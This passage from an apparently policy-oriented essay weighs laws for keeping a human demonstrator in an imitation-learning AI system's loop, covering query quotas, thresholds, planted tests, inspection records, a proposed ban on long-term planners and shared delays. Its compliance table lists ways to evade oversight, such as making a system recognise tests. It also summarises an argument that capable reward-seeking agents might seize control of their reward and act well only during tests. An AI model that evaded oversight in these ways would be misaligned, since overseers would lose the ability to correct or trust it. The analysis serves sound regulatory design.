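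In Anthropic's test of approval requests, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, which supports the first part of this argument. A law that required a human to approve every command, and treated that approval as sufficient, would have protected the weaker safeguard.

Green's proposal still allows human involvement. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

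Some legal scholars would keep the human but define the job better. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, treat people with dignity or simply accept responsibility. These jobs need different skills and powers, so a law should specify which one it means. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions that assume this, for example by having several people decide together and others check the overseers.

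The demonstrator chooses an action instead of judging a recommendation, so the job is better defined than that of most overseers Green describes. But the demonstrator can't correct actions the imitator takes without asking. If α is too high, a law that merely requires a demonstrator would reassure the public about those actions.

Green puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce an algorithm, and the train rule puts it on whoever wants to remove a person. A law for the imitator could do both. Before launch, the developer would have to show that its demonstrator makes good decisions under realistic conditions. Before loosening the threshold, it would have to show that the new one was as safe as the old.

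### What should the law fix?

The table compares five possible requirements.

| Requirement | How an operator could comply but weaken the safeguard | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum query rate | Fill the quota with trivial questions | The probabilities that each model gave at each query |
| A ceiling on α | Remove the models that disagree, or cut their prior weights | The full collection of models and every change to it |
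| Planted test cases | Make the system recognise tests | Unannounced cases in the deployed system |
| A minimum time for answers | Let an inattentive person wait for the clock | The same person's answers to planted cases |
| Published query rates | Raise α to make the system look more capable | α and its history, next to the rates |

A minimum query rate is the easiest requirement to understand and probably the worst. Suppose the law requires one query per thousand steps, but the imitator has learned enough to need only one per ten thousand. Over 10 million steps, it would need 1,000 queries but have to make 10,000. The demonstrator would answer nine unnecessary queries for each useful one and might start answering from habit. The operator could also raise α until the imitator stopped making the 1,000 useful queries, then fill the whole quota with trivial ones, and an inspector who only counted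 queries would not see the difference.

It would still be useful to have the demonstrator handle a small quota of randomly chosen steps. The demonstrator would get practice on ordinary cases, and the answers could be used to check the imitator's performance on steps it would normally take alone. The law should count these steps separately from the queries that disagreement triggers.

A law could cap the threshold α, but the protection a given α provides depends on the system. An α of 10⁻⁹ limits the chance of failure to one in a thousand if the true model's prior weight w is one in a million, but guarantees nothing if w is one in a billion. The law should therefore limit α/w, the bound on the chance of failure, and make the developer justify its estimate of w.

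This limit would give developers a reason to use too few models. In the travel-agency simulation, with 531,441 equally likely models, a limit of 0.1 per cent would allow an α of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the operator kept only ten equally likely models, w would appear to be one in ten and α could rise to 10⁻⁴. The calculated bound would still be 0.1 per cent, but the operator would almost certainly have deleted the true model.

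Planted cases can catch this trick, because an imitator without the right model will sometimes act differently from the human and not ask. An inspector could create such cases from the developer's records, for example by deleting every answer about floods, retraining a copy of the imitator on the rest, and checking whether the copy asks for help when a flood occurs. If it asked in each of 300 independent cases like this, its true failure rate on them would probably be below 1 per cent.

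No set of tests can catch a harmful model that acts only after an event nobody thought to include. A low α/w protects against such a model if the true model is in the collection. The two requirements therefore work best together, because the tests can expose a poor collection and the limit on α/w covers surprises that the tests miss. Tests with planted cases also work for today's AI agents, which have no α to regulate.

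A minimum answer time would stop an operator from giving the demonstrator only five seconds to answer, but it can't make the demonstrator use the time to think. In simulator experiments described by Rutten and colleagues, most pilots found it hard to follow a procedure that kept a newly woken colleague out of decisions for a fixed period. Some called it unrealistic, especially if the colleague was the captain. A better rule would let demonstrators take as long as they need and require the system to wait in a safe state, as German law requires of self-driving vehicles. Where waiting is dangerous, the developer would have to get a different fallback approved in advance.

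Publishing query rates could embarrass cautious operators, as it might for driverless taxi companies. Operators could instead report the rates confidentially to the inspector, along with α, any changes to the models, and how often the demonstrator disagreed with the top-ranked model.

### What an inspector would need to see

A government inspector would need the records that a private auditor would use to recalculate θ. The inspector would also need every past setting and the reason for each change, because a developer could raise α and restore it before a visit. Staffing records would show who was on duty, how long they took and whether they were qualified. The inspector would have to test the deployed system without warning, since a copy prepared for inspection might have a different threshold.

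Some rules already require parts of this. Under the Chinese Ministry of Transport's guidelines, operators must send important vehicle data to the authorities in real time, keep data from at least the last 90 seconds before an accident, and record any remote commands. For an imitator, 90 seconds would be too short, because the model that caused an accident might have left or entered the top set months earlier.

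The inspector could adapt the FRA's process for one-person trains to approve a looser threshold. The developer would replay past queries at the higher α and report every case in which the system would have acted alone and chosen something the demonstrator rejected. The developer would also have to explain why new situations should resemble the old ones. Assessing that explanation requires judgement, and a small agency could struggle to find people who know more about the system than its developer does.

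The law would also have to cover every product the developer sells for the same work. Otherwise, the developer could move customers to one that never asks the human demonstrator.

### Forbidding the rival

A government could remove the competitor that makes the human look expensive, instead of requiring developers to keep the human. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) makes a proposal that would have this effect. It covers long-term planning agents, which are AI systems designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. The paper's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to obtain as much reward as possible.

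They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to take control of its reward and stop humans from interfering. Tests couldn't establish whether a particular agent was safe, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over, and a test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape control would itself be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability. Regulators would estimate an agent's capability from the resources used to build it, such as computing power and large pre-trained models, and developers would have to report what they were building with those resources.

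A ban would be easier to check than a rule about demonstrators, because an inspector can look for a huge training run more easily than for a lapse in somebody's attention. It would also reduce the competitive pressure that Shimi worried about, in which imitation loses to methods that reach superhuman ability. If nobody could legally sell the most capable planners, customers would have less to gain by abandoning the imitator.

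But the ban wouldn't cover an imitator with no demonstrator, which is cheaper and isn't designed to plan towards a long-term goal. A developer could therefore dismiss the human and still obey the law. Developers would be under less pressure to match superhuman performance, but they would still be under pressure to save wages and time. A government that adopted the ban would still need a rule about when imitators must ask the demonstrator.

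The definition would also be hard to apply. Companies train many of today's language models partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning, then use them as agents on long tasks. A regulator would have to decide how long a plan must be to count as long-term. Cohen's own idea of combining a safe predictor with a planner that tries to outperform the human might also fall under the ban, depending on how far ahead it planned.

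Society could lose a great deal under a ban, since capable planners might make discoveries that no human demonstrator could. Supporters of the ban have to argue that the danger outweighs this loss, while those who favor a rule requiring a demonstrator can make the weaker claim that society should pay for a human where a mistake would be worst.

### Competition across borders

A rule that binds every competitor costs each company much less than a promise it makes alone. On GDPval's figures, a company that voluntarily passed 1 per cent of its tasks to an expert would be nearly six times as expensive as a rival that never asks. If the law required every company to do the same, customers would choose between paying about $4 a task for AI with this expert help and $361 for the expert alone. Few would stop using AI because of the added cost.

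Equal treatment reduces the reward for lobbying or cheating only if the law covers the competitors that matter. Airlines, railways and petrol stations have to operate where their customers are, so inspectors can find them, but a customer can buy an AI service from another continent in seconds.

A government can partly solve this by regulating sales instead of developers. The EU's AI Act applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. A demonstrator rule could work the same way, and if the market were large, the rule would have some influence abroad. But it wouldn't cover a foreign developer that used an unsupervised system for its own research and sold only the results. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe fell far less when one company slowed down alone than when a rule covered all three companies. A country that regulated only its own company would get something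 like the smaller reduction.

The Investors Exchange (IEX), a stock exchange in the United States, shows how a shared delay works within a single exchange. Incoming orders pass through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During that time, the exchange can update certain orders to the latest market price before a faster trader takes advantage of the old one. No trader can pay to skip the cable, so nobody on the exchange has to worry that a competitor will.

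Traders can still use other exchanges, so IEX also needed help from the regulator. In 2016 the SEC decided that a delay this short didn't disqualify IEX's prices from protection, so other markets generally couldn't ignore a better price there. The old New York trading floor had lost the same protection because people answered too slowly. One of the New York exchanges copied the delay in 2017 but dropped it about two years later, and most US trading never went through such a delay.

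A law could require every AI system to pause before an irreversible action, whether or not a human is involved. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible. If each of those actions took an extra two minutes, a rival that normally needs two seconds per step would average about three seconds. A demonstrator could answer many of the most important queries during these pauses, which every competitor would also have to make. The operator would still have to pay the demonstrator, but it would lose less business to faster rivals by waiting for an answer.
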